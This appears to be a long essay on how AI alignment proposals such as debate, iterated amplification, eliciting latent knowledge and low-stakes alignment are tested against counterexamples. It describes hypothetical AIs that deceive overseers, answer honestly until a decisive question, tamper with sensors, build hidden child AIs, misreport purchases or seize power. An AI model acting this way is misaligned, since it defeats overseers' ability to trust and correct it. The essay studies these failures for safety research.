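A breaker can't refute the theorem by describing a manipulator, however devious, because the theorem already allows for manipulators. A breaker can still object to how often the imitator may have to ask for help. The imitator is safe only while an honest model stays above the cut-off, so *α* has to be smaller than the honest model's share of the weight. Up to 1/*α* models can each hold a fraction *α* of the weight, and each could disagree at a different time, so the imitator may have to ask for help roughly 1/*α* times. If the honest model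 starts with a millionth of the weight, that is about a million requests. If it starts 100 bits behind the manipulators, the number is about 10³⁰, which is more than any demonstrator could answer.

Christiano raised this problem in the forum discussion of the paper. He said that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he would not be surprised if an honest one took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, which would make an overhead proportional to the ratio of their weights unworkable. Cohen thought a proportional overhead would be bearable, which implies he expected a much smaller gap. The reviewer of Xu's post makes the same complaint about any system that pauses when its hypotheses conflict. If it pauses for every slight conflict, it will never act, and if it ignores slight conflicts, the manipulators win because they are astronomically more probable than the truth.

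The theorem therefore changed the argument. A breaker who invokes manipulating agents against the imitator no longer needs to defend a story about other universes, but does need to argue that honest models start with much lower prior probability than manipulative ones. The imitator would then fail on competitiveness, because it would be safe but too inefficient to use.

### Whether to admit such a story

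A builder might dismiss these stories. Matolcsi himself says that probably none of this matters in the real world in the intermediate term, since there are more ordinary reasons why honest Oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on. The original story is also physically impossible if taken literally, because no physical machine can compute the universal prior. But a breaker can retell it with a learner that approximates the prior, or with an Oracle that reasons about simulations, and neither version breaks any law of nature. The story therefore counts under the worst-case standard, but dismissing it looks reasonable under a rule that requires a defensible probability, because the main estimates differ by dozens of bits and rest on intuition.

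A builder who wants to meet the worst-case standard could instead state an assumption that excludes the stories. One suggestion is to instruct the AI to give no probability to worlds in which something is simulating it. A critic pointed out that this works only if the designers choose the prior, whereas a network that learns to answer general questions has whatever prior its training gives it. Xu mentions a more specialised defence, making the choice of programming language depend on precise historical details so that distant agents cannot tell which users to target. This defence assumes that those details are hard to simulate and that agents in different universes cannot cooperate.

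In *Mundane solutions to exotic problems* (2021), by contrast, Christiano still works through exotic cases but expects their solutions to be ordinary. A sound general method should handle strange failures without containing any theory about them.

The SmartVault shows how that might work. Suppose the predictor forecasts a quiet room because it gives a high probability to simulators who will fake the picture. The owners could ask whether the forecast depends on somebody faking the picture. They understand the question, and it has a definite answer. A direct translator would say yes, just as it would if a robber were faking the picture, and nobody would need to think about other universes. A human simulator would say no in both cases.

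On this view an exotic story is admissible, but a method that solves the ordinary problem should need no special defence against it. However, the reporter is also a learned model, so a breaker may tell a story in which the manipulators control it and answer honestly until they are asked the one question that matters to them. The builder then has to show that training would not favour such a reporter, or that its owners could realistically check its answers often enough to catch it.

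## How exactly a proposal must be described before it can be broken

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda spelled out what their imitator does and what they assume about its models, so a breaker of their theorem has a fixed target. Few alignment proposals are that exact. For example, a builder who says that AI assistants will help people check a model's work has described many possible methods, which differ in how the assistants are chosen and trained and how their reports are acted on.

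A proposal that covers a family of designs is hard to break because the builder can switch designs to meet each objection. A critic might object that assistants as capable as the model could side with it against the people. The builder answers that the assistants could be much weaker. When the critic objects that weak assistants would miss the model's subtler tricks, the builder answers that they could be as capable as the model. No single choice of assistants survives both objections.

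The builder has shown that for every world *w* in *W* there is some training method *T* that works in *w*. Developers would still not know which method to use. They can train a model by only one method, so they need a single *T* that works in every *w* in *W*. People who argue about one objection at a time can easily settle the first, weaker claim and believe they have settled the second.

### Attacking the whole family first

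Christiano and colleagues let the builder start with a loose idea, such as training only on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker first looks for a test case that defeats every method of that kind. If this is difficult, the builder fills in details, which makes the breaker's job easier. Neither side has to be fully precise as long as it seems clear who would win, but both should always be able to become more precise. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, believing it could be formalised. If they couldn't make a vague counterexample precise, they would conclude that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

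One of the breaker's objections applies to a whole family of proposals, in which AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows. The family includes debate and iterated amplification, which rely on people breaking a hard task into parts small enough to judge. Nobody has fully specified these techniques, and they may not work, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they do. The breaker objects that gradient descent may learn some facts far more efficiently. This objection doesn't depend on how the assistants are trained, so the builder can't answer it by specifying the training differently.

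A breaker can concede the missing details of a proposal only when the counterexample doesn't depend on them. Christiano described imitative generalisation, the search for a predictive model that people can understand, as a family of algorithms. He claimed only that his story about a model that simulates atoms breaks "the most obvious implementations", so a builder could respond by finding a less obvious one.

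### Steps left to human ingenuity

Holden Karnofsky sent ARC two deliberately sketchy proposals that he called stubs. One would add a term to the loss that rewards the model for thinking in human concepts. In his simplified version, the model scores higher when people studying its "digital brain" find it easier to probe and discover more interesting things there. A network with a neuron for diamonds would therefore score higher than one whose neurons match nothing familiar.

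The other stub would make the model build a much smaller model, too weak to outwit its human supervisors, to do the same predicting and reporting. Karnofsky hoped that a human simulator would build a bad small model, because it should be harder for a small model to imitate a larger mind's reasoning than to think about the world directly. He also saw that imitating a person might be easy enough even for a small model.

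ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered both stubs. The replies to Karnofsky focused on the reward for using human concepts. One pointed out that the best predictor may use concepts that people cannot understand. A model that has to use human concepts would then predict less well, and developers who left out the reward would outcompete those who included it.

Karnofsky asked why this argument didn't defeat every proposal, since they all push training away from the solution that takes the least compute. The answer was that it matters which part of the system needs the extra compute. Suppose training the reporter takes 10% as much compute as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's compute then raises the total by about 9%, from 110% to 120% of the predictor's. Making the predictor reason differently could take far more, because it might lose the concepts that make its reasoning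 efficient. The stub was vague, but it specified that the new term would apply to the predictor, and that was enough for the breaker.

Another reply asked how the developers would measure whether people understand the network. If the score rewards interesting discoveries, training will produce neurons that look interesting, whether or not the model uses them to make its forecasts. If the proposal names one of today's methods for studying networks, a breaker can easily construct a counterexample. If it leaves the researchers to invent something better, the counterexample is that "they don't think of anything clever".

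All research depends on people having ideas, but Karnofsky offered the stub as a way to train a model, and if the idea never comes, there is no method to run. He could still argue that researchers will probably think of something, citing past progress. That would be a reasonable case for funding the research, but it would not meet the worst-case standard.

Christiano and colleagues hold themselves to the same rule. If the best Bayes net for prediction has no variable for "diamond", the parts that correspond to diamonds might still be obvious to people who saw it. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they still want to describe how people would recognise a correct match in any Bayes net they might receive. They don't expect anyone to have time to carry out the procedure, but a breaker could use the description to look for a net on which it goes wrong.

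### The dispute over iterated amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a person, *H*, and a simple AI agent, *A*[0], which is too limited to do anything dangerous that the person couldn't recognise. In the amplification step, the person tackles harder tasks with the help of many copies of the agent. In the distillation step, developers train a new agent to do quickly what this slow team can do. They then repeat the process with the new agent. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the formula:

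*A*[*n* + 1] = Distil(Amplify(*H*, *A*[*n*]))

The team is meant to be more capable than the agent it trains, so that it can catch the agent if it misbehaves.

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's scheme, and Christiano added replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of it. His general complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection, but the answers seemed to make other difficulties worse. He could not see any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole scheme work.

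| Yudkowsky's objection | Christiano's reply | What the disagreement was about |
|---|---|---|
| A system made of well-meaning parts may do harm if no part understands what the whole is doing | He agreed, but said the scheme would combine its parts in ways that avoid the kinds of optimisation that cause trouble | Which premise the scheme relies on |
| An AI able to imitate people almost perfectly would already be dangerous, and a poorer imitation could have hidden bad effects | He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and did not rely on it | What the scheme is |
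| Checking a million untrusted predictors against one another would make the system a million times slower | He agreed that this would be fatal, but had suggested it only as one possible approach | What the scheme is |
| People who each think for one day could not together invent advanced mathematics | He disagreed, and wanted to find simple tasks on which they could test their intuitions | How far people can divide up thinking |

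The objection about imitation shows how much can depend on how exactly a proposal is described. Yudkowsky described a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory emit mobile-phone signals. Testing that the program solves the cube is easy, but testing that it does nothing else is much harder. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would do nothing the person wouldn't. Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was the most interesting idea in the scheme, but argued that it fails once the copy is imperfect.

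Christiano replied that he hoped instead to have a smarter overseer, with some access to the agent's reasoning, detect side effects, and to use other techniques to identify the situations in which the agent was likely to fail. Alex Zhu then wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu calls it a common misconception that the scheme consists entirely of amplifying an agent and imitating the result. Imitation gets each new agent started, but most of the assurance comes from rewarding it for work its overseers approve of, and from occasional thorough audits with severe penalties for subversion. Yudkowsky's argument may therefore be a good one against pure imitation, but it does not refute Christiano's scheme.

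Careless reading only partly explains this. Zhu's earlier drafts contained serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct. Yudkowsky did not want to spend much time arguing with the guide until he knew how much of it Christiano agreed with. One reader of the discussion thought most of the progress had come from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations, which is a slow way to find out what a proposal is.

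Even the term "HCH", short for "humans consulting HCH", covered two versions of the scheme. It describes a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Most people took it to mean that the copies could only pass questions down and answers back. By 2018 Christiano meant a stronger version, in which they could also talk to one another and write in a shared memory. Zhu asks how people who know no calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this would be difficult in the weaker version, but that in the stronger one they could accumulate the knowledge in the shared memory, working like ants in a colony.

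But an ant does not understand its colony, so the stronger version is more vulnerable to the objection about well-meaning parts. A builder who uses the stronger version to answer the question about rockets can't switch to the weaker one when a critic asks who understands the whole system. Zhu raises a similar worry, listing among the scheme's main open problems whether people can divide up every task they care about without becoming the "human transistors" of a powerful AI.

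Critics could make more precise objections where the scheme was described more precisely. Christiano had argued for it by induction, with guarantees at each step that an agent performs well on average and never tries to escape correction. A commenter on Zhu's guide pointed out that a team could meet both guarantees and still miss a rare kind of misbehaviour in the agent it was training, so the induction also needed a guarantee that the team could detect such misbehaviour. The commenter thought Christiano might already have meant this, but that he should say so.

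Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections "legitimate difficulties" and accepted many of them. Zhu says that people often confuse Christiano's optimism about the research with a claim to have solved the problem. An objection that identifies an unsolved problem counts heavily against a finished method, but less against a research plan, which is expected to have unsolved problems.

### Debate and the argument nobody can check

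Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function to show that it doesn't, and the opponent replies that one step relies on a library that behaves differently. Eventually the judge only has to check which version of the library is installed.

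The 2018 debate proposal included a theorem that a judge with limited computing power can reach correct answers to questions far too hard for it to solve alone, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible. But real debaters have limits too, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit those limits.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers that might be its factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob chooses a range to dispute, and she divides that one into ten in the same way. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that one of her claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If he chose at random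 for 600 rounds, he would have about two chances in 10⁶⁰⁰ of reaching a factor.

This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge could run the quick test in this example, but many questions have no such test. Debaters in earlier experiments produced obfuscated arguments without anyone planning it. The 2018 theorem remains true, because a debater with unlimited computing power could find the factor. Barnes's counterexample challenges the assumption of unlimited power, which was easy to identify because the theorem stated it.

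### Changing one rule

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what Bob has to do. In their "prover-estimator" protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and each round goes roughly as follows:

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
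4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

Alice is rewarded for exposing errors in Bob's probability estimates, but only if she correctly says whether each estimate is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, so he wins. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so his estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so her reward is very small.

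The obfuscated arguments problem seemed to threaten recursive methods in general, but this protocol avoids it by changing who chooses the next subclaim. A breaker who treated that choice as an unimportant detail would have rejected all recursive methods too soon.

The new rule makes things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can undermine a correct argument by expressing slight doubts about many of its steps. The theorem therefore includes a condition called stability. A way of dividing up the claim is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, however the errors are related.

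For example, suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 100 steps, one false step invalidates the proof. If exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so *ρ* is 100.

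The theorem has two halves, in which *d* is the number of levels of subclaims:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can divide the claim up stably and answer every subclaim correctly, she can earn an average of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice chooses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to *p*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error, where *p* is the proportion of questions she answers correctly.

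If the debaters learn to play well, Alice therefore does best by answering almost all questions correctly. Only completeness requires stability. When Alice can defend a true claim only with an unstable argument, the protocol rejects the claim. A breaker who describes such a claim has shown that the protocol is not useful for that claim, but not that it rewards lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers might have a computer check mathematical proofs and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

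### Meeting the conditions or attacking them

A breaker who found a case in which every condition held and dishonesty was still rewarded would have found an error in the proof. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report such an error in an earlier version, whose main theorem was wrong because of how they had defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors, found and corrected the error. The old definition used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims, whereas the new one limits how much each subclaim's overall probability may change. Nobody could have found this kind of mistake in a proposal that said only that the judge should be wary of delicate arguments.

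The conditions are also open to attack. The amount of computation Bob needs grows with *q*·2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. The exponential factor is 64 when *q* is 2, but about a billion when *q* is 10, so the result is practical only if *q* stays small. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a breaker using the worst-case standard could point to the few that Alice answers wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary.

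A follow-up paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it was not. It presents a simpler protocol that covers the same kind of problem and gives a guarantee for every question. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim to pursue at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument.

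Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of finding one of her errors by picking a paper from the 66 at random. If she instead says that 50 support it, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to error.

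If *ρ* is 4 at each of three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false answer. About 293 debates would then give a 99% chance of exposing it. By comparison, if each claim had 99 subclaims, someone checking every final claim would have to check 970,299 of them.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask human judges questions can do much better on arguments of this form. Suppose *ρ* is 50 at each of three levels. For any method of checking, there is a way to change the correct answers to some of the final claims so that the conclusion reverses, but a checker who asks *m* questions has at most an *m* in 125,000 chance of noticing. The checker would need at least 62,500 questions for an even chance. A builder who wants debate to handle such arguments must therefore drop the assumption that the protocol can only ask people questions.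 Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they leave open other ways of relaxing the assumption.

Neither theorem shows that training will produce the right debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a good strategy by describing a procedure that would construct it, but nobody can run the procedure because it requires the true answers as input. The strategy may also depend on what Alice does. In the newer protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but experiments on language models would have to test that.

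Both papers also assume that people judge the final, simple claims correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that people's systematic errors are still an unsolved problem, and so is the possibility that debaters will hide information in their subclaims. ARC's argument about how much work it takes to discover facts also still holds, because ARC had already assumed that debate works. If breaking the predictor's knowledge down into claims that people can judge takes more work than anyone can do, the SmartVault's owners cannot meet the theorems' conditions.

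## Counterexamples aimed outside what a proposal claims

Every alignment proposal has a scope, the set of problems and conditions for which its builder claims it works. A counterexample from outside that scope does not refute the claim, though the claim may be too narrow to keep anyone safe. For example, a theorem about debate is still true if the SmartVault's owners cannot meet its conditions, but they need something else.

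A builder can limit the scope of a proposal's promise by shrinking *W*, the set of worlds, or by narrowing *F*, the definition of failure. Christiano narrowed *F* in 2018 when he defined alignment so that honest mistakes don't count as failures, and shrank *W* in 2021 when he suggested starting with worlds in which no single decision can do much harm. In its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC asks only for answers to questions that people already understand, but it also widens *F* by requiring competitiveness.

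### An assistant that buys the wrong fruit

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property "intent alignment" in an interview with Filan on AXRP (2021). It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an AI goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still calls the AI aligned. Under this definition, an aligned AI may also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

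The apples case therefore doesn't count against the claim. A breaker needs a case in which the assistant has a different motive. Suppose the developers reward an assistant for low spending and satisfied customers. It knows that the operator wants oranges, but it buys apples because they are cheaper and falsely reports that the shop had run out of oranges. The operator gets the same fruit as before, but this assistant is not trying to do what the operator wants.

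It may be hard to tell the two assistants apart. Christiano admits that his definition is extremely imprecise, and that we can't infer an AI's motives from its training objective. Evolution selected people for reproducing, for example, but people aren't motivated to reproduce as much as possible. In the comments, a critic described a system that infers what people want from how they behave, and may arrive at an entirely wrong goal if its assumptions about behaviour are wrong. The critic asked whether such a system is mistaken about what the user wants or is pursuing something else. A defender of the definition thought this system would not be aligned, but granted that the boundary was fuzzy.

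A builder could exploit the fuzziness by calling every failure an honest mistake. The builder should therefore say in advance what behavior would show that the AI wasn't trying, such as continuing to buy apples after the operator has corrected it.

Another commenter thought that some honest mistakes could be as bad as betrayal. A well-meaning AI might give people new powers faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or try to help with a moral question and produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. The commenter put the risk that such an AI would corrupt human values above 20% if superhuman AI comes soon, about as high as the risk from badly motivated AI. Christiano agreed that the problem was real, but guessed that work on it would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective and wanted it to have a different name. He also accepted that nobody should use a definition to settle which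 problems deserve attention.

### Decisions that can't do much harm alone

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano limits *W* to low-stakes situations, where people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This limit excludes worlds in which AI systems can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

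Formally, his goal is that the AI's total loss should exceed an aligned AI's by at most a constant multiple of *ρk*√*T*, where *ρ* is the largest possible loss from one decision, *T* is the number of decisions, and *k* is the delay, in decisions, before developers can train on the results.

Suppose a purchasing system can lose at most £10 per decision and the delay is 100 decisions. If the constant is 1, the allowance after a million decisions is £10 × 100 × 1,000, or £1 million, which is £1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is £10 million, or 10p per decision, so the average loss shrinks as the system keeps learning. But if a single decision could bankrupt the company, *ρ* would be the company's whole value, and the allowance would exceed that.

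Two natural failure stories are not counterexamples to a proposal with this goal. In the first, the system meets an unfamiliar kind of invoice and pays it wrongly until the developers retrain it, but the low-stakes assumption makes that loss small. In the second, the system works faithfully for years and then transfers all the company's money abroad. That story may be realistic, but the low-stakes assumption rules out such a transfer.

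Christiano gives a counterexample that does address what the proposal claims. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps spread over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can still go badly wrong through these small steps. Retraining doesn't help, because the overseers can't tell which steps were harmful, and a human simulator would reassure them about every one. The assumption therefore rules out sudden disasters but leaves the central difficulty of the SmartVault. Christiano expected that a good training objective would require something like "knowing what the model knows".

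In a discussion of the post, a reviewer suggested that this assumption is cleaner than some others because it restricts the environment and not the AI. A builder might instead assume that the AI is trying to maximise the true reward. Christiano objected that this assumption is unclear when several versions of the reward agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in this way, so a builder who assumed the right version would be assuming away the problem.

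A builder also can't rely on the assumption if their own method makes single decisions dangerous. Christiano said that the builder is responsible for high stakes introduced by the algorithm. Delay raises a similar worry, because a method that can retrain a system only once a year may make *k* so large that the bound becomes useless.

A later reader of the post thought existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment. The reader did not say what evidence supported this, and success on tasks that people can check would be weak evidence about harmful steps that nobody recognises. The reader also noted that many stories of AI disaster now rely on a deceptive system changing the world abruptly and irreversibly. If the reader is right about both, most of the remaining danger lies outside the scope of low-stakes alignment.

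### Questions that people already understand

ARC calls its version of ELK "narrow" because the model only has to answer questions that already mean something to people and have an unambiguous answer. Christiano and colleagues want such answers for cases like an AI's forecast that shows people who look safe and happy. The ordinary explanation is that the AI kept them safe and a working camera recorded it. But the camera might be pointing at a film, or the people might be automata or actors trained to look happy. The reporter must not confirm the ordinary explanation when it is false. It doesn't have to describe what really happened, and "it just happened by chance" would be an acceptable answer if the truth involves technology that people don't understand.

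Suppose somebody asks an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch, and the reporter then says that there is a strawberry on the plate. Objecting that the object isn't really a strawberry fails as a counterexample, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries. It works better to ask where the object came from. If the reporter says that somebody picked it from a plant, the answer is plainly false. A critic can also ask where a plant came from, and keep going back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

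Many important questions are outside this scope, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI can act well without answering them. In their sketch, a person uses narrow answers to judge only what might happen to them over the next 24 hours, such as whether they missed a meal. From the possible futures the AI is considering, they choose the version of themselves they would most trust to decide next. That person chooses another, and so on. The chain may eventually reach people wise enough to answer the hard questions, and the AI picks the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

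The plan assumes, among other things, that it is fairly easy to keep people safe while an AI pursues complicated goals. Christiano and colleagues concede that small errors at each step could lead the chain astray, but they consider this much the same risk people run when they make choices that shape who they become. A breaker might describe thousands of slight manipulations, none of which looks wrong. This would count against the claim that narrow answers are enough, but it would not refute narrow ELK if every answer along the way were true.

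### A perfect translator and an unsafe plan

*Is ELK enough? Diamond, Matrix and Child AI*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, assumes that the builder has completely succeeded and the reporter is a direct translator. It then examines whether that reporter always reveals where the diamond is.

A plan could tamper with every sensor and feed each one what it would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. If the tampering never ends, the real diamond no longer affects the forecast. An efficient predictor might then stop tracking the real diamond and use the same variable for the simulated one, which behaves exactly as an undisturbed diamond would. The direct translator would read that variable and answer that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief had taken the real one. The post claims only that such a predictor is possible, efficient and accurate,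 not that it is likely.

The owners could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to keep track of this, because its shortcut works only if the tampering never ends. But suppose the plan builds a "child AI" that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child AI will do, but it can predict that the camera will show the diamond in place. Similarly, an ordinary chess player facing Magnus Carlsen can predict the result without predicting his moves. The predictor may then keep no record of tampering either, so the owners need another question, such as whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper. The post warns that this could continue, with each new kind of plan requiring a question that nobody thought to ask.

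These examples do not refute the claim that a reporter reveals what the predictor knows, because the predictor does not know where the real diamond is. One commenter added that an AI can't use knowledge it lacks to betray anyone. The reply was that the planner, the part that chooses the actions, may be separate from the predictor and may know more. The commenter had imagined a single network in which planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, so the reporter could draw on what the planner knows. The post's author agreed that the examples would not apply to that design, and concluded that ELK is insufficient when the overseers have no access to the planner.

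The examples therefore count against a different claim, that a reporter attached only to the predictor is enough to screen plans. This matters for the SmartVault, where a separate search proposes the plans. Even a search that contains no knowledge can favour plans that leave the predictor without the relevant information, because the reporter gives reassuring answers about those plans.

A builder might try asking one general question, "Why will the camera show the diamond?" In the child AI's case, an honest answer should mention the child AI, because the forecast depends on it. But nobody has shown that this question would expose every such plan.

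### When the right answer costs too much

To judge competitiveness, ARC compares every ELK method with an unaligned benchmark, the system developers would train if they didn't care about honest answers. Christiano and colleagues want an honest system to use only slightly more computation than this benchmark, but they don't give an exact limit.

Their objection to using AI assistants as teachers depends on this condition, because the objection is only that people may need far more computation than gradient descent to learn the same facts. Suppose it takes one unit of computation to train the predictor, and 50 units to train assistants that can teach people everything it knows. On a budget of about one unit, people learn only part of it. A bad reporter can then give the answers of a person who has learned everything the budget allows. It makes no mistakes that the overseers can detect, but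 it fails when the SmartVault exploits a fact that would have taken too much computation to teach. Using all 50 units might not close the gap for long, since a rival could use 50 units to train a larger predictor that knows still more.

The objection does not apply to a builder who never claimed that the method could compete with an unaligned system. The builder might expect governments to forbid the unaligned system, or might want a method for one careful laboratory with no rivals. ARC could dispute that expectation, but would need another counterexample to show that the method itself fails.

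In a discussion of the ELK report, someone asked Christiano for a method that solves the problem and fails only because it is too inefficient. He replied that developers who don't mind losing capability could train a model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen, and use science and debate to improve people's predictions. That limits the model to what people can work out with help. He knew of no method that would let an honest system become arbitrarily capable with a very large but bounded slowdown, and thought finding one would be major progress. He guessed that keeping the slowdown below some enormous limit would be about as hard to guarantee as keeping it below tenfold.

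He also doubted that unlimited time would fix the teaching method. The assistants would still learn from finite data and might generalise badly. People might never discover some facts, however long they deliberated. A process with its own goals might also arise during such a long deliberation and take control of it. He admitted that these counterexamples were "a bit of a mess" and that he would like crisper ones.

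The competitiveness condition reflects a real pressure on developers, and it also gives the breaker a straightforward objection to a method that otherwise seems to work. Christiano acknowledged that ARC stresses competitiveness partly because its counterexamples would otherwise become increasingly strange. A builder who can justify dropping the condition has to answer only those stranger counterexamples.

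### Who will solve the part left out

Builders object when a proposal is faulted for not solving a problem it was never meant to solve. Christiano and colleagues list several problems that they don't address, including the complexity of human values and the meaning of "agency", so it would be unfair to reject a method for ELK for leaving them unsolved. Christiano also thinks that researchers who demand a complete solution tend to reject every idea immediately. If they get stuck on an easier part of the problem, they would also have got stuck on the whole problem.

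A defender of intent alignment argued for partial solutions with an example about coins. Somebody will toss a fair coin 21 times, and you must say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can easily build a machine that misreports each toss with a probability of 1%, or try to build a perfect one, with a 50% chance of finishing in time. The imperfect machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. If you try to build the perfect machine and guess when you don't finish, you are right 75% of the time. The imperfect machine is the better choice here because its errors are small and rarely change the answer. The perfect one would be better if the easy machine went wrong in just the cases that decide the result.

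The breaker's reply concerns the whole plan. Each part may do its own job while all of them leave out the same hard problem. ARC's outline of a wider plan shows what to look for. It imagines an AI, trained to bake delicious cakes, that becomes clever enough to seize power and force everyone to give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, developers would do the following:

1. Search for instructions that would let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes.
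2. Use ELK to translate any incomprehensible model of the world in those instructions into terms people understand.
3. Have people score possible futures, mainly by whether humans stay safe and keep their options open.
4. Train a new AI on those scores.

Christiano and colleagues believe that ELK contains much of the difficulty of alignment. But they concede that the new AI might behave well in training and seek power afterwards, even if developers carried out the plan perfectly. A breaker who raises this has found a problem with the plan rather than with ELK. They reply that the same techniques would probably help, because in both problems training must favor an honest model over another with the same loss.

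An objection outside a proposal's scope can be dropped if the overall case for safety doesn't need the part that the builder left out. If the case does need that part and someone has undertaken to supply it, the breaker should take the objection to them. If nobody has, the objection defeats the overall case, though the proposal may still be a sound part of a better one.

| What the builder leaves out | Does the case for safety need it? | Who has undertaken to supply it? |
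|---|---|---|
| Well-meant mistakes that corrupt people's values | Disputed; Christiano thinks it less urgent than motives | In the 2018 discussion, a critic knew of nobody working on it full time |
| Single catastrophic decisions | Yes, unless safeguards make them impossible | Christiano planned to turn to them after the low-stakes problem, and ARC now hopes to estimate their probability |
| Moral questions that people can't yet understand | Eventually | Future people, if the chain of delegates works |
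| What a separate planner knows | Yes, if the planner can exploit the predictor's ignorance | A builder who trains the planner and gives the reporter access to it |
| The extra cost of an honest system | Yes, if developers compete | Whoever could bind all developers to pay it |

Proposals can also depend on one another. Christiano hoped that finding out what a model knows would help with both low-stakes decisions and catastrophes. ARC's plan for ELK assumes that methods such as debate can produce honest assistants, and the debate theorems assume that people judge simple claims correctly. A counterexample to any of these can therefore affect proposals whose builders had set that problem aside. It is also hard to check whether a proposal does what it claims when nobody has defined the problem. In 2021 Christiano could state the low-stakes goal as a formula, but he wrote that he didn't quite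 know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

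## Counterexamples that would also defeat human overseers

Some failure stories would come true even if a person did the AI's job. A breaker may object that a clever argument could talk the AI into something terrible, that it will meet situations unlike anything in its training, or that it may change for the worse once it has power. But clever arguments also mislead people, life puts them in situations their upbringing never prepared them for, and power corrupts some of them. A builder may therefore refuse to count such a story against a proposal, for these reasons:

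1. The objection applies to a person as much as to the AI.
2. People accept human judgement as the standard for what an AI should do.
3. If the standard itself fails to meet a demand, the demand cannot disqualify a proposal.

The argument is sometimes clearly right. Suppose a breaker rejects an AI that sorts insurance claims because it would misread some badly handwritten forms. The clerk who now does the job would misread them too, so the objection gives the insurer no reason to keep the clerk. The counterexamples that worry alignment researchers are harder to dismiss this way, and each of the three premises can fail.

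### Whether the AI would fail as a person does

A builder who says that the objection applies equally to a person must show that the AI would go wrong in a similar way and about as often. Language models give the builder some support, because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing. A well-known argument for pessimism holds that a superintelligent AI would most want a world that people would find basically worthless, and would be powerful enough to bring it about. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether an AI first trained on human writing must want such a world. The essay takes seriously the possibility that training instead produces a tangle of strange drives that merely happened to earn good ratings, but finds this less worrying for systems of intermediate ability.

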